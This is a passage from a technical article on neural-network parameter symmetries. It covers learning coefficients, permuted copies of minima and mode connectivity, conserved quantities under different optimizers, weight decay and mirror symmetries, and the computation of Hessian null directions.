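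A model with one parameter t and two outputs shows why it need not. If the outputs are (t² − 1, t³ − t), they trace a curve that crosses itself at the origin, at t = 1 and t = −1. Near t = 1 the loss for the target (0, 0) is about 8(t − 1)², so λ is 1/2, as at an ordinary point. The crossing doesn't change λ because λ depends only on the loss near each parameter, and the two branches that meet in the space of functions come from parameters that are far apart. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp, or sharp point, at the origin. The loss there is t⁴ + t⁶, so λ is 1/4.

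Graziani's theorem makes the same distinction for whole networks. Let g be the dimension of the symmetry group. If small weight changes can change a given function in p − g independent ways at every real parameter that computes it, then λ = (p − g)/2 and m = 1, even if the surface of functions crosses itself at that function. In one worked example, three separate orbits compute the same function, p − g is 8 and λ is 4. If the number of independent ways falls to h at one of the parameters, λ is at most (p − g + h)/4, which is the same bound as in matrix factorisation when the orbit has its full dimension.

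λ can also drop where the surface of functions is smooth. The network b·(ax)ᵏ with one input has a single coefficient baᵏ, so its functions form a straight line. But when the target is zero and k is at least 2, λ is 1/(2k), while the symmetry count gives 1/2, because the loss b²a²ᵏ is very flat around a = 0.

The theorem excludes functions that arise when the architecture degenerates, for instance through an inactive neuron. In such cases, surplus capacity made the count wrong for matrices. The theorem's condition on the parameters holds automatically for some networks with one hidden layer, such as those with cubic activations whose hidden layer is no wider than the input and no narrower than the output. For deep networks, the known guarantee requires a very high activation power, for example above 72,900 with two hidden layers of width 10.

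### What exact algebra can reach

Other models require resolving the singularity or finding a shortcut. The best-known shortcut uses the Newton polygon, or the Newton polyhedron if there are more than two parameters. Each term xᵅyᵝ of the loss gives a point (α, β), and the polygon bounds the convex hull of these points and all points above and to the right of them. The diagonal enters this region at some point (δ, δ), and in favourable cases λ = 1/δ. For x² + y², the entry point is (1, 1) and λ is 1. For (xy(x + y))², it is (3, 3) and λ is 1/3.

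The polygon overestimates λ for the single neuron. Measured from the optimum (1, 1), the loss is (x + y + xy)², whose lowest-order terms are (x + y)². The diagonal enters the polygon at (1, 1), which suggests λ = 1, but the correct value is 1/2. The polygon depends on the coordinates, and these coordinates obscure that the loss is the square of a single quantity. Replacing y by y − x lowers the estimate to 3/4, and further corrections of this kind lower it to 2/3 and then 5/8. The estimates approach 1/2 but never reach it, because y is an infinite power series in x along the hyperbola W0.

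*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) solves this problem for every polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. It proves that the corrections can stop after fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps, where d_x and d_y are the highest powers of x and y. If the polygon is still unfavourable at that point, λ is 1/k, where k is the multiplicity of the repeated factor responsible. For the neuron, the limit is five steps, k is 2 and the algorithm returns 1/2.

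They applied the algorithm to polynomial networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer, with two free parameters. With squared activations, λ fell from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five. The five-layer calculation took 220 seconds, mostly to write out the loss as a polynomial. With cubic activations, the four-layer case took about 20 minutes and the five-layer case did not finish within an hour. The algorithm could also work on a large network with all but two weights frozen, if one can find a polynomial that bounds the loss from both sides up to constant factors.

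No comparable method exists for more than two parameters. The substitutions that work in two dimensions do not extend easily to higher ones, and the best known bound on the computation Hironaka's general procedure needs grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. According to Aoyagi, learning models are hard even for specialists because their Newton polyhedra are usually unfavourable and their singularities are not isolated.

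Software for complex numbers does not solve the problem either. Existing programs can calculate the Bernstein–Sato polynomial for small cases, and the complex counterpart of λ is the largest root of this polynomial with its sign reversed. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that −λ is also a root, but not always the largest, and that there is no known way to tell which root it is. For x² + y² + z², the roots are −1 and −3/2, so the complex counterpart is 1, whereas λ is 3/2.

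Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, tries to compute λ by combining the coefficients 1/(2k) of individual null directions in a trained network, adding them for independent directions and taking the smallest where directions cross. The results match Aoyagi's formulas in simple models where one can list all the ways the singular directions meet, and the method needs that list. For the 4 × 4 factorisation with H = 2 and target zero, adding 1/4 for each of the 16 null directions at the origin gives 4 and taking the smallest gives 1/4, but λ is 3.5.

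## Permutations: copies of a minimum and the points where they meet

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, together with their weights, is a discrete symmetry, so it adds nothing to the symmetry count. It still affects λ at parameters where two neurons coincide, and it complicates comparisons between separately trained networks.

### Up to H! copies of each solution

The H neurons in a hidden layer have H! = 1 × 2 × … × H orderings, so each solution has up to H! copies. The two hidden layers of the 784-512-512-10 network give (512!)², or about 10²³³³. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives a count of about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This can be done to each neuron independently,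 which multiplies the number of copies by 2ᴴ.

If all the neurons differ, the nearest copy is a nonzero distance away, so permutations and sign flips create no flat directions. But swapping two of 512 unrelated neurons of similar size changes the layer's weight vector by only about 9% of its length, and *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proves that this ratio approaches zero as the layer widens.

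The copies also leave λ and m unchanged. Reordering neurons only renames coordinates, so the low-loss regions around the copies have the same shape and volume. Once ε is small enough for these regions to be separate, having H! copies only multiplies the constant c in the volume law by H!.

This factor becomes a constant in the free energy. If the prior treats all neurons alike, every copy contributes equally to the marginal likelihood, and the free energy is lower by log H! than a calculation around one copy gives. For the two layers of width 512, the correction is about 5,372. By comparison, λ log n is about 3.7 million with 60,000 data points and λ = 334,341, the value from counting rescalings, and it grows with n. Restricting the prior to a single ordering of the neurons and rescaling it to integrate to one leaves the free energy unchanged, so the copies do not make the model any more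 probable.

Permuted copies of a minimum cause problems for methods that approximate the posterior. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) estimated the posterior of a two-neuron network from 10,000 checkpoints, and its main peak appeared twice. A Gaussian approximation has one peak, so it can match only one copy well, which makes its estimate of the log marginal likelihood log H! too low. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Rochussen, 2024) removes all copies but one by holding selected weights constant.

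### Where two neurons coincide

If two neurons have identical weights, swapping them changes nothing, so two copies meet at that parameter. A small example shows what happens to W0 there. Take one input x, two neurons and the output a₁s(w₁x) + a₂s(w₂x), where s(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is softplus, a smooth version of ReLU without the rescaling symmetry. The target is s(x), which needs only one neuron. Written as (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂), the optima form three lines:

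- (1, t, 1, 0), where the second neuron has no output weight and t can be any number
- (t, 1, 0, 1), the same line with the neurons swapped
- (1, 1, u, 1 − u), where the neurons coincide and share the output weight.

The third line crosses the first at (1, 1, 1, 0) and the second at (1, 1, 0, 1), so it joins the two copies. Starting from (1, 0.3, 1, 0), one can raise w₂ to 1, shift the output weight from the first neuron to the second, and lower w₁ to 0.3, all without changing the loss. Carroll's duplicate ReLU neurons can split their output weight in the same way.

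Away from the crossings, the loss has positive curvature in three of the four directions at each point on the first two lines, so λ is 3/2. On the whole third line, including the crossings, λ is only 5/4. The swap symmetry accounts for this at the midpoint (1, 1, ½, ½). Raising w₁ by d and lowering w₂ by d gives the same output as doing the opposite, because the two results are swapped copies of each other. The output is therefore an even function of d and changes only in proportion to d², so the loss grows as d⁴ and this direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. The average of the incoming weights and the sum of the output weights add 1/2 each, and the split between the output weights adds nothing.

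Softplus has no continuous symmetry, so the symmetry count is 4/2 = 2 everywhere. The low-loss volume where the neurons coincide grows relative to the rest as n^(1/4), so the posterior slowly concentrates there as n increases.

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, describe the general case for smooth activations without rescaling symmetry. If a task needs exactly three neurons, a network with three has 3! = 6 isolated optima. Adding a fourth neuron turns them into a single connected set of 60 flat pieces. One neuron has zero output weight in 24 of these pieces, and two neurons coincide in the other 36. In deeper networks, one extra neuron per layer is enough to connect all the copies.

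Without a surplus neuron, a path between copies has to leave W0. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) constructs such paths by pulling two neurons together while training all the other weights. After the neurons meet, the path runs in reverse with the two swapped. At the meeting point, the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has at most one negative eigenvalue and at least one zero eigenvalue for each neuron in the next layer. The zeros arise because the output weights can be split between the two neurons in any proportion. This freedom also allows every other reordering of the layer at the same loss, because one neuron's output weights can be transferred to the other, leaving the first free to match any third neuron and replace it. In experiments on a toy problem and on handwritten digits, some of the meeting points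 were saddles.

### One valley after matching

In 2018, two groups found curves of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks, a phenomenon called mode connectivity. Linear mode connectivity is the stronger property that the loss stays low along the straight line between two networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the linear interpolation of the losses at its endpoints.

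Reordering alone can produce a barrier. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x| with incoming weights (1, −1). Swapping its two neurons gives a copy with weights (−1, 1). The average of the two weight vectors is (0, 0), and the network with those weights always outputs zero.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that most solutions found by SGD have no loss barrier between them once their neurons are reordered to match. The formal version requires sufficiently wide networks. It ignores rescaling, on the grounds that SGD tends to balance the weights.

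Before matching, the barriers were often as high as possible. For example, the average of two ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 did no better than guessing. Nobody can search all the orderings, so Entezari and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained networks to compare barriers between separately trained networks with barriers between random reorderings of a single network. The barriers were similar, both before and after a partial search for better orderings. This would be expected if all the solutions were close to being copies of one another, but it does not show that a good ordering exists for a given pair.

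### Matching as an assignment problem

Git Re-Basin looks for such an ordering directly. One of its methods compares activations. For each layer, it makes a table with a row for every neuron of network A, a column for every neuron of network B, and entries that measure how similarly the two neurons respond to the training data. It then pairs the neurons to maximize their total similarity. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly, and each layer can be solved separately.

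Weight matching needs no data. It reorders B's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to A's. With two hidden layers, permutation matrices P₁ and P₂ and no biases, it maximises

⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩,

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The middle term contains both permutations, so the best order for one layer depends on the order of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard with two or more hidden layers, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a constant factor of the best (unless P = NP). But if all permutations except one are fixed, only a linear assignment problem remains. The algorithm solves it for one layer after another, in random order, until nothing changes. This takes seconds to minutes and may end at a solution that is not the best.

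A third method trains the permutation to lower the loss at the midpoint between the networks. It gave the lowest barriers but was far slower.

In 2022, these methods removed the barrier for simple networks on handwritten digits, and weight matching did so for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but did not remove it. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the ResNet result required layer normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and that later work extended it to batch normalisation and to networks without normalisation. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions by hand that no reordering connects linearly, so the conjecture, if true, depends on training as well as architecture.

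Matching networks in pairs does not show that they all share a single valley. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that a network may need one ordering to match a second network and a different ordering to match a third. In its experiments with three networks, loss barriers under a common ordering fell as the networks got wider, which is the first evidence that one ordering might suffice.

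### Transformers need rotations too

One can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the function, so permutations alone are not enough to match two transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) match feedforward neurons and attention heads by permutation, and the residual stream by a rotation or reflection. They compare heads through their query-key and value-output products, which the continuous symmetries of attention leave unchanged. An exact formula gives the rotation that brings two sets of residual-stream weights closest together. Their best method then adjusts all the transformations to lower the loss near the middle of the path between the two networks.

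| Barrier in test loss | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat the residual stream, so comparing them shows the effect of allowing rotations. The permutations hardly changed during this training, but the rotation did. A rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and the method chooses them to lower the training loss along the path between the two networks. The zero barriers are still real, because every transformation preserves the second network's function and Theus and colleagues measured the barriers on test data. These results show that a connecting rotation exists, but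 comparing weights alone did not find it. The models were small, with six layers, and a barrier remained between the language models.

Later work applies these ideas to larger models. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) matches the channels of SwiGLU layers by solving an assignment problem before transferring skills between language models, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) studies models with billions of parameters. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually need no matching because their neurons keep the roles they had after pretraining, according to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026).

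Some continuous symmetries need no matching. A mixture-of-experts layer uses a softmax to choose between several subnetworks, and adding the same vector to the gating weights of every expert does not change the layer's output. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) proves that this shift does not affect the loss barrier between two networks. Along the line between them, every expert receives the same fraction of the shift, and the softmax cancels it.

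### How many pieces the optima form

Rescaling is different because averaging does not preserve a product of weights, which is why there is a barrier between the single neuron's optima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that the barrier has no upper limit whenever a network can fit its data exactly and has a rescaling symmetry between its last two layers. Under a mild further condition, this holds even after reordering the neurons between those layers. The proof uses arbitrarily large weights, and if the weights are bounded, so is the barrier along the rescaling orbit. If a path through W0 has curvature at most κ and its ends are a distance D apart, the straight line between them stays within about κD²/8 of W0 when κD is small.

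The same paper counts the connected pieces of W0 for linear networks with l square, invertible weight matrices. Any optimum can be turned into any other by inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between each of the l−1 pairs of neighbouring layers. Invertible matrices form two connected pieces, one with positive determinant and one with negative, so W0 has 2^(l−1) pieces at any width. Swapping two neurons changes the sign of the determinant, so if each layer has at least two neurons, reordering them can put any two optima in the same piece, though the path between them may be curved.

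A skip connection, which adds the input of one or more layers to their output, can reduce the number of pieces. With three layers of one neuron each and target x, the optima without a skip satisfy w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂). This excludes the axes of the (w₁, w₂) plane, so the optima form four pieces, one for each quadrant. With a skip around the first two layers, the condition becomes w₃ = 1/(w₁w₂ + 1). This excludes the hyperbola w₁w₂ = −1, which divides the plane into three regions, so the optima form three pieces.

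### Networks built without these symmetries

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, tested the role of symmetry by removing it. In one design, they fixed a random subset of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants throughout training. The subset differs from neuron to neuron, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable. In the other design, they replaced the activation function with one that multiplies each signal by a sigmoid of a fixed random mixture of all the signals in the layer. They measured the barrier at the midpoint between separately trained networks that shared the same constants.

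| Network and task | Standard | After Git Re-Basin | New activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights almost eliminated the barrier in three of the four cases, without any matching. The new activation helped much less, even though Lim and colleagues prove that it leaves no permutation or rescaling symmetry. Removing the exact symmetries may still leave many approximate copies of a minimum. Fixing weights may work better because the fixed weights are large (their standard deviation is about 1, compared with 0.03 for the trained ones), which gives each neuron a similar role in both networks.

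Another of their experiments suggests that the fixed weights do more than remove copies. Along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained weights, the loss fell steadily in 26% of 300 standard ResNets, 87% of ResNets with the new activation and all ResNets with fixed weights. This line involves only one network, so there is no second ordering of the neurons to match.

Fixing weights improved Bayesian training for some networks but not others. A 16-layer fully connected network reached 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its standard form and 55% with fixed weights, but a 20-layer ResNet reached 82% in both versions. Trained networks with fixed weights were often about as far apart as standard ones, so being closer together does not explain their lower barriers.

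## Where training ends up along the flat directions

Which point of an orbit a network reaches depends on the starting weights and the training procedure, since the loss is the same at every point of the orbit. The relevant parts of the procedure are the step size, the noise in the gradients, weight decay and the optimizer, which is the rule that turns gradients into steps.

### What gradient flow conserves

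Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let L_w and L_q be the derivatives of the single neuron's loss with respect to its two weights. The gradient is perpendicular to the generator (w, −q), so wL_w − qL_q = 0. Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −L_w and q at the rate −L_q, which gives

d/dt (w² − q²) = −2(wL_w − qL_q) = 0.

The imbalance C = w² − q² therefore keeps its starting value. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives the same law for every ReLU neuron in a network, where C is the sum of the neuron's squared incoming weights and bias minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. With batch normalisation, gradient flow conserves the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector.

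Suppose the neuron starts at (2, 1) and learns ReLU(x). Then C = 3, and at the end of training q = 1/w, so w² − 1/w² = 3. This gives w² = (3 + √13)/2, so the neuron ends at about (1.817, 0.550). A neuron that starts at (√2, √2) computes the same initial function, but its C is 0 and it ends at (1, 1).

For two linear layers with output UVx, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product UV. The gradients are then UᵀG for V and GVᵀ for U. It follows that VVᵀ and UᵀU both change at the rate −(UᵀGVᵀ + VGᵀU), so the matrix

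VVᵀ − UᵀU

stays constant. With h hidden units, this symmetric matrix contains h(h + 1)/2 independent numbers, fewer than the h² directions of the symmetry group. The other h(h − 1)/2 directions are rotations. According to Zhao and colleagues, rotations give no conserved quantity of this kind, only a restriction on how the weights move, similar to a total angular momentum of zero. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, give the complete list of conservation laws for a single attention head and prove that a skip connection around a block does not change the block's laws.

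### Finite steps and gradient noise

A gradient step with learning rate η changes C by η²(L_w² − L_q²), because the terms proportional to η cancel. For the single neuron, each step multiplies C by 1 − 4η²(wq − 1)². Training from (w, q) = (2, 1) with η = 0.05 reduces C from 3 to 2.96 and ends at (1.807, 0.554).

In a larger network, C can grow as well as shrink, depending on whether the incoming or outgoing weights have larger gradients. Kunin and colleagues derived a formula for this drift that includes weight decay. Its predictions matched the measured values almost perfectly over 100 epochs of training VGG-16, an image classifier.

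Gradient noise has a larger effect because it continues after the network reaches an optimum. Each example's gradient is perpendicular to the generator, so the terms proportional to η still cancel, but those proportional to η² do not. Suppose the labels have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and SGD uses one example per step with η = 0.01. The neuron gets close to the curve wq = 1 within about a hundred steps. C then shrinks by about 0.01% per step, halving about every 6,900 steps, as the neuron moves along the curve towards (1, 1).

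*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) calls this the law of balance. It contrasts SGD with gradient descent plus injected noise, which drifts along the orbit without converging.

In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result for rescalings and similar symmetries. Each orbit normally has exactly one point, possibly at infinity, where the noise in the different weights balances, and SGD drifts towards it. The weights on the two sides need not be equal in size there. For a two-layer linear network whose inputs and label errors are both uncorrelated and of equal variance, the ratio of the first layer's sum of squared weights to the second's equals the ratio of inputs to outputs. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, that ratio is 78.4. SGD can therefore drift towards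 sharper points as well as flatter ones. The drift stops if the network fits every example exactly, because the noise is then zero.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the penalty γ(w² + q²) to the loss. On the curve wq = 1, w² + q² equals (w − q)² + 2, so the penalty is smallest at (1, 1). The penalty also pulls the neuron slightly off the curve, to w = q = √(1 − γ).

Under gradient flow with weight decay, C shrinks as exp(−4γt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Marcotte and colleagues prove that every conservation law still holds in a time-dependent form like this one, so the influence of the starting point fades at a known rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.00005, C halves about every 35,000 steps.

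Batch-normalised weights have no such balanced point. Their gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so every finite gradient step lengthens the vector, while weight decay shortens it. Kunin and colleagues show that once the two effects cancel, the vector turns at a constant speed that depends only on the learning rate and the weight decay. For the values above, it turns by about a quarter of a degree per step.

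### Adam

Most large networks are trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Marcotte and colleagues analyse a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient, so all weights move at the same speed. Training the single neuron then conserves |w| − |q| instead of w² − q². In numerical tests on larger linear layers, they found no conserved quantity.

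| Training from (2, 1) | What determines the end point | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | w² − q² = 3 | (1.817, 0.550) |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.05 | w² − q² falls to 2.96 | (1.807, 0.554) |
| Simplified Adam | w − q = 1 | (1.618, 0.618) |
| SGD with noisy labels, long run | Balanced noise | Near (1, 1) |
| Weight decay, γ = 0.01, long run | Smallest penalised loss | (0.995, 0.995) |

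Adam can also change which function a network learns. If we rotate the query and key weights of an attention head before training, every gradient descent step rotates in the same way, and the query-key product is the same as without the rotation. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so its steps depend on the choice of axes.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that differed only by such rotations. Under Adam, the copies separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as copies that differed by a random perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the rotated copies' query-key products differed by 56% of their size.

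Singh also compared nine optimizers on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. The four that respect rotations, including gradient descent, had average errors below 0.3 at their best learning rates. Adam's error was between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate where it fitted the data. The difference between the two groups was less clear for other matrix sizes, where Shampoo, one of the four, usually did worse than Adam.

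### Whether weight decay makes singularities irrelevant

Weight decay reduces the single neuron's curve of optima to one point, where the regularized loss has positive curvature in every direction. Critics of singular learning theory have argued that networks trained with weight decay therefore don't have the zero eigenvalues and singularities that the theory describes.

Weight decay removes the ReLU rescalings and the softmax shifts but leaves rotations, which preserve the sum of squared weights. It can also leave flat directions that depend on the solution. For example, if two duplicate ReLU neurons together fit ReLU(x), the penalised optima satisfy q₁ = w₁, q₂ = w₂ and w₁² + w₂² = 1 − γ. These points form an arc, so one of the three original flat directions remains.

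Defenders of the theory give two answers. One is that some flat directions come from the target function rather than the architecture, so the penalty does not affect them. This is true of the duplicate neurons, but not in general. For a single neuron with target zero, the penalised loss w²q² + γ(w² + q²) has an isolated minimum at the origin, and λ rises from 1/2 to 1.

They also answer that the penalty bends the valleys only slightly, so the singularities of the original loss still shape learning. This answer is weakest when n is large and γ is fixed. If a Bayesian learner uses the penalised loss with a fixed γ, the penalty begins to restrict the flat directions once n is well above 1/γ, which is 20,000 for γ = 0.00005. In Watanabe's theorems, the prior stays fixed as n grows. This corresponds to a γ proportional to 1/n, so λ keeps its original value.

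### Mirrors that attract training

Weight decay can also move a network towards a singularity. Suppose the target is c·ReLU(x) for a small positive c. If c > γ, the penalised optimum has w² = q² = c − γ. Otherwise the only optimum is w = q = 0, so the neuron outputs zero even though the target is not zero.

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) explains this through mirror symmetries, which are reflections of the weights that leave the loss unchanged. On the mirror, the gradient has no component perpendicular to it, so neither gradient descent nor SGD can leave. Projecting any other weight vector onto the mirror shortens it, so weight decay pulls the weights toward the mirror. Ziyin proves that if weight decay is strong enough, every minimum lies on the mirror.

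The mirrors correspond to simpler networks. Rescaling symmetry leads to neurons whose weights are all zero, rotation symmetry to matrices of lower rank, and permutation symmetry to identical neurons. When Ziyin trained ResNet18 with weight decay, neurons in the second-to-last layer formed groups with similar activations, which rarely happened without it.

Gradient noise can have the same effect without weight decay. Close to a mirror, each SGD step multiplies the distance to it by a random factor. Suppose the factor is 1.6 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so gradient descent on the average loss would move away from the mirror. But two steps, one of each kind, multiply the distance by 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a typical SGD run moves towards it. This happens when the learning rate is high or the gradients are noisy.

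Coinciding neurons, inactive neurons and matrices of reduced rank are also typical singularities of W0. Ziyin's result gives a reason training might reach these points even though they have zero volume. It does not show that SGD follows the Bayesian posterior, because the attraction depends on the learning rate and weight decay, not on λ.

### Training without the symmetries

If mirrors trap training in solutions that are too simple, removing the symmetries should help. In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) propose syre, a method that pulls the weights towards a small random vector, fixed before training, instead of zero. Points on a mirror then no longer have the smallest penalty, and the gradient there points away from the mirror. They prove that this removes all mirror symmetries with probability one if the network has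 only countably many. Rotations produce uncountably many, and removing those also requires a slightly different decay strength for each weight.

With a small random vector, the method hardly changed the accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It helped more where collapse was a known problem. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 images without labels, 70% of the eigenvalues that describe the variation of the last layer's features were close to zero. With the method, none were, and the accuracy of a simple classifier using these features rose from 22.2% to 32.5%. With ordinary training, the previous layer's features had given 46.8%, so removing the symmetry closed about 40% of the gap between the two layers.

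*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) breaks the rotational symmetry of attention by adding random biases to the queries and values, with new biases for each batch. Training does not adjust these biases, so rotating the other weights changes the output. A single fixed bias would not be enough, because rotations that leave it unchanged would remain symmetries.

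Their main motivation was Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimizer that moves through weight space without friction. Rotational symmetry conserves angular momentum under ECD, so some of the motion can go into rotations that do not lower the loss. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 500 million tokens and report the better of two runs:

| Optimizer | Validation loss, usual attention | Validation loss, random biases |
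|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 3.38 | 3.53 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |

The three optimizers that at least approximately respect rotations improved, and AdamW, which does not, got worse. This pattern fits the explanation, but the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the network. These models used the PReLU activation function. With the more common GELU, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 without the biases, better than any result in the table, and the biases lowered it by only 0.03. The average gain on logic puzzles was not statistically significant.

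The biases also made some attention heads easier to interpret. A head can give a token more attention by aligning that token's key with the average query bias. In one head, the tokens with the most strongly aligned keys were words that often begin sentences, such as "Considering" and "Given".

### What conserved quantities reveal

In the online post *PSA*, Lucius Bushnaq calls the conserved quantities of neural networks mostly boring, because they only specify a network's position along its flat directions. In physics, by contrast, a gas behaves differently at high energy than at low energy.

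In reply, a commenter pointed out that the gradients do change along the orbit. The commenter had used rescaling to minimize them, and reported that this sped up learning and let them train networks of more than 100 layers without skip connections. Zhao and colleagues also found that conserved quantities affect training speed and the sharpness of the final minimum. Under gradient flow, the single neuron's product v = wq changes at the rate −2(v − 1)√(C² + 4v²), so near the optimum the error shrinks at a rate of 7.2 for C = 3, compared with 4 for C = 0.

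C can even affect which function the network learns if several fit the data. Suppose a network has output w₁q₁x₁ + w₂q₂x₂ and one training example, the input (1, 1) with label 1. Any weights whose products v₁ = w₁q₁ and v₂ = w₂q₂ add up to 1 fit this example. If both q's start at zero, gradient flow keeps v₁ and v₂ in the same ratio as C₁ and C₂. Starting with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 gives C₁ = 4 and C₂ = 1, so the products end at 0.8 and 0.2. Starting with both w's at 1 makes the products end at 0.5 and 0.5. Both networks initially output zero everywhere, but after training the first outputs 0.8 on the new input (1, 0) and the second outputs 0.5.

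Bushnaq's argument therefore works for comparing finished networks on the same orbit, but not for predicting which function training will find. Weight decay and gradient noise also change C during training, so its final value may be more informative about the training procedure than about the starting weights.

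## Finding the symmetries of a given network

We can search a trained network for flat directions in three steps: compute its null directions, remove those that result from the architecture, and follow the rest to check whether the network's function stays the same. The third step is necessary because a null direction may not be flat.

### Computing null directions

Given N probe inputs, the Jacobian J has one row for each output on each probe input and one column for each weight. Each entry is the derivative of that output with respect to that weight. A vector v is a null direction if Jv = 0. For the single neuron and a positive input x, the row is (qx, wx), and multiplying it by the generator (w, −q) gives zero.

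Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, obtain the same directions from the Hessian of a function-matching loss, which is half the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed and original networks. This loss is zero at the original weights, even if training stopped before reaching an optimum. Its Hessian there is JᵀJ/N, which has no negative eigenvalues and the same null directions as J. The task loss is less suitable because, away from an optimum, its Hessian can have nonzero curvature in the direction of an exact symmetry.

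For p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and finding all its eigenvectors takes time proportional to p³. The matrix for the 784-512-512-10 network would fill 1.8 terabytes in single precision. Multiplying the Hessian by vectors without forming it takes less time and memory, since automatic differentiation computes each product in about the time it takes to compute one gradient.

The Lanczos method needs only such products. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian repeatedly, and makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. After k products, the Hessian restricted to the span of these vectors is a k × k matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of the full Hessian. If we keep the vectors, they take memory for kp numbers. Lanczos finds isolated large eigenvalues quickly, but it is poorly suited to finding a large null space, because in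 exact arithmetic one starting vector yields only one null vector.

Huang and colleagues therefore use LOBPCG, a related method that improves a block of k directions together. They report these costs for k = 64:

| Network | Full Hessian | Block of 64 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 4,611 parameters | 85 MB, 10 seconds | 1.2 MB, 39 seconds |
| Vision transformer, 22 million parameters | 1.9 million GB, months to assemble | 5.6 GB, about 1 second per product |

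Even 64 directions are a tiny sample. With 512 probe images and 1,000 outputs, the vision transformer has 512,000 equations for 22 million weights, which leaves about 21.5 million null directions. Nobody can list so many, but we can project any chosen vector onto the space they span. The formula for this projection is

I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J.

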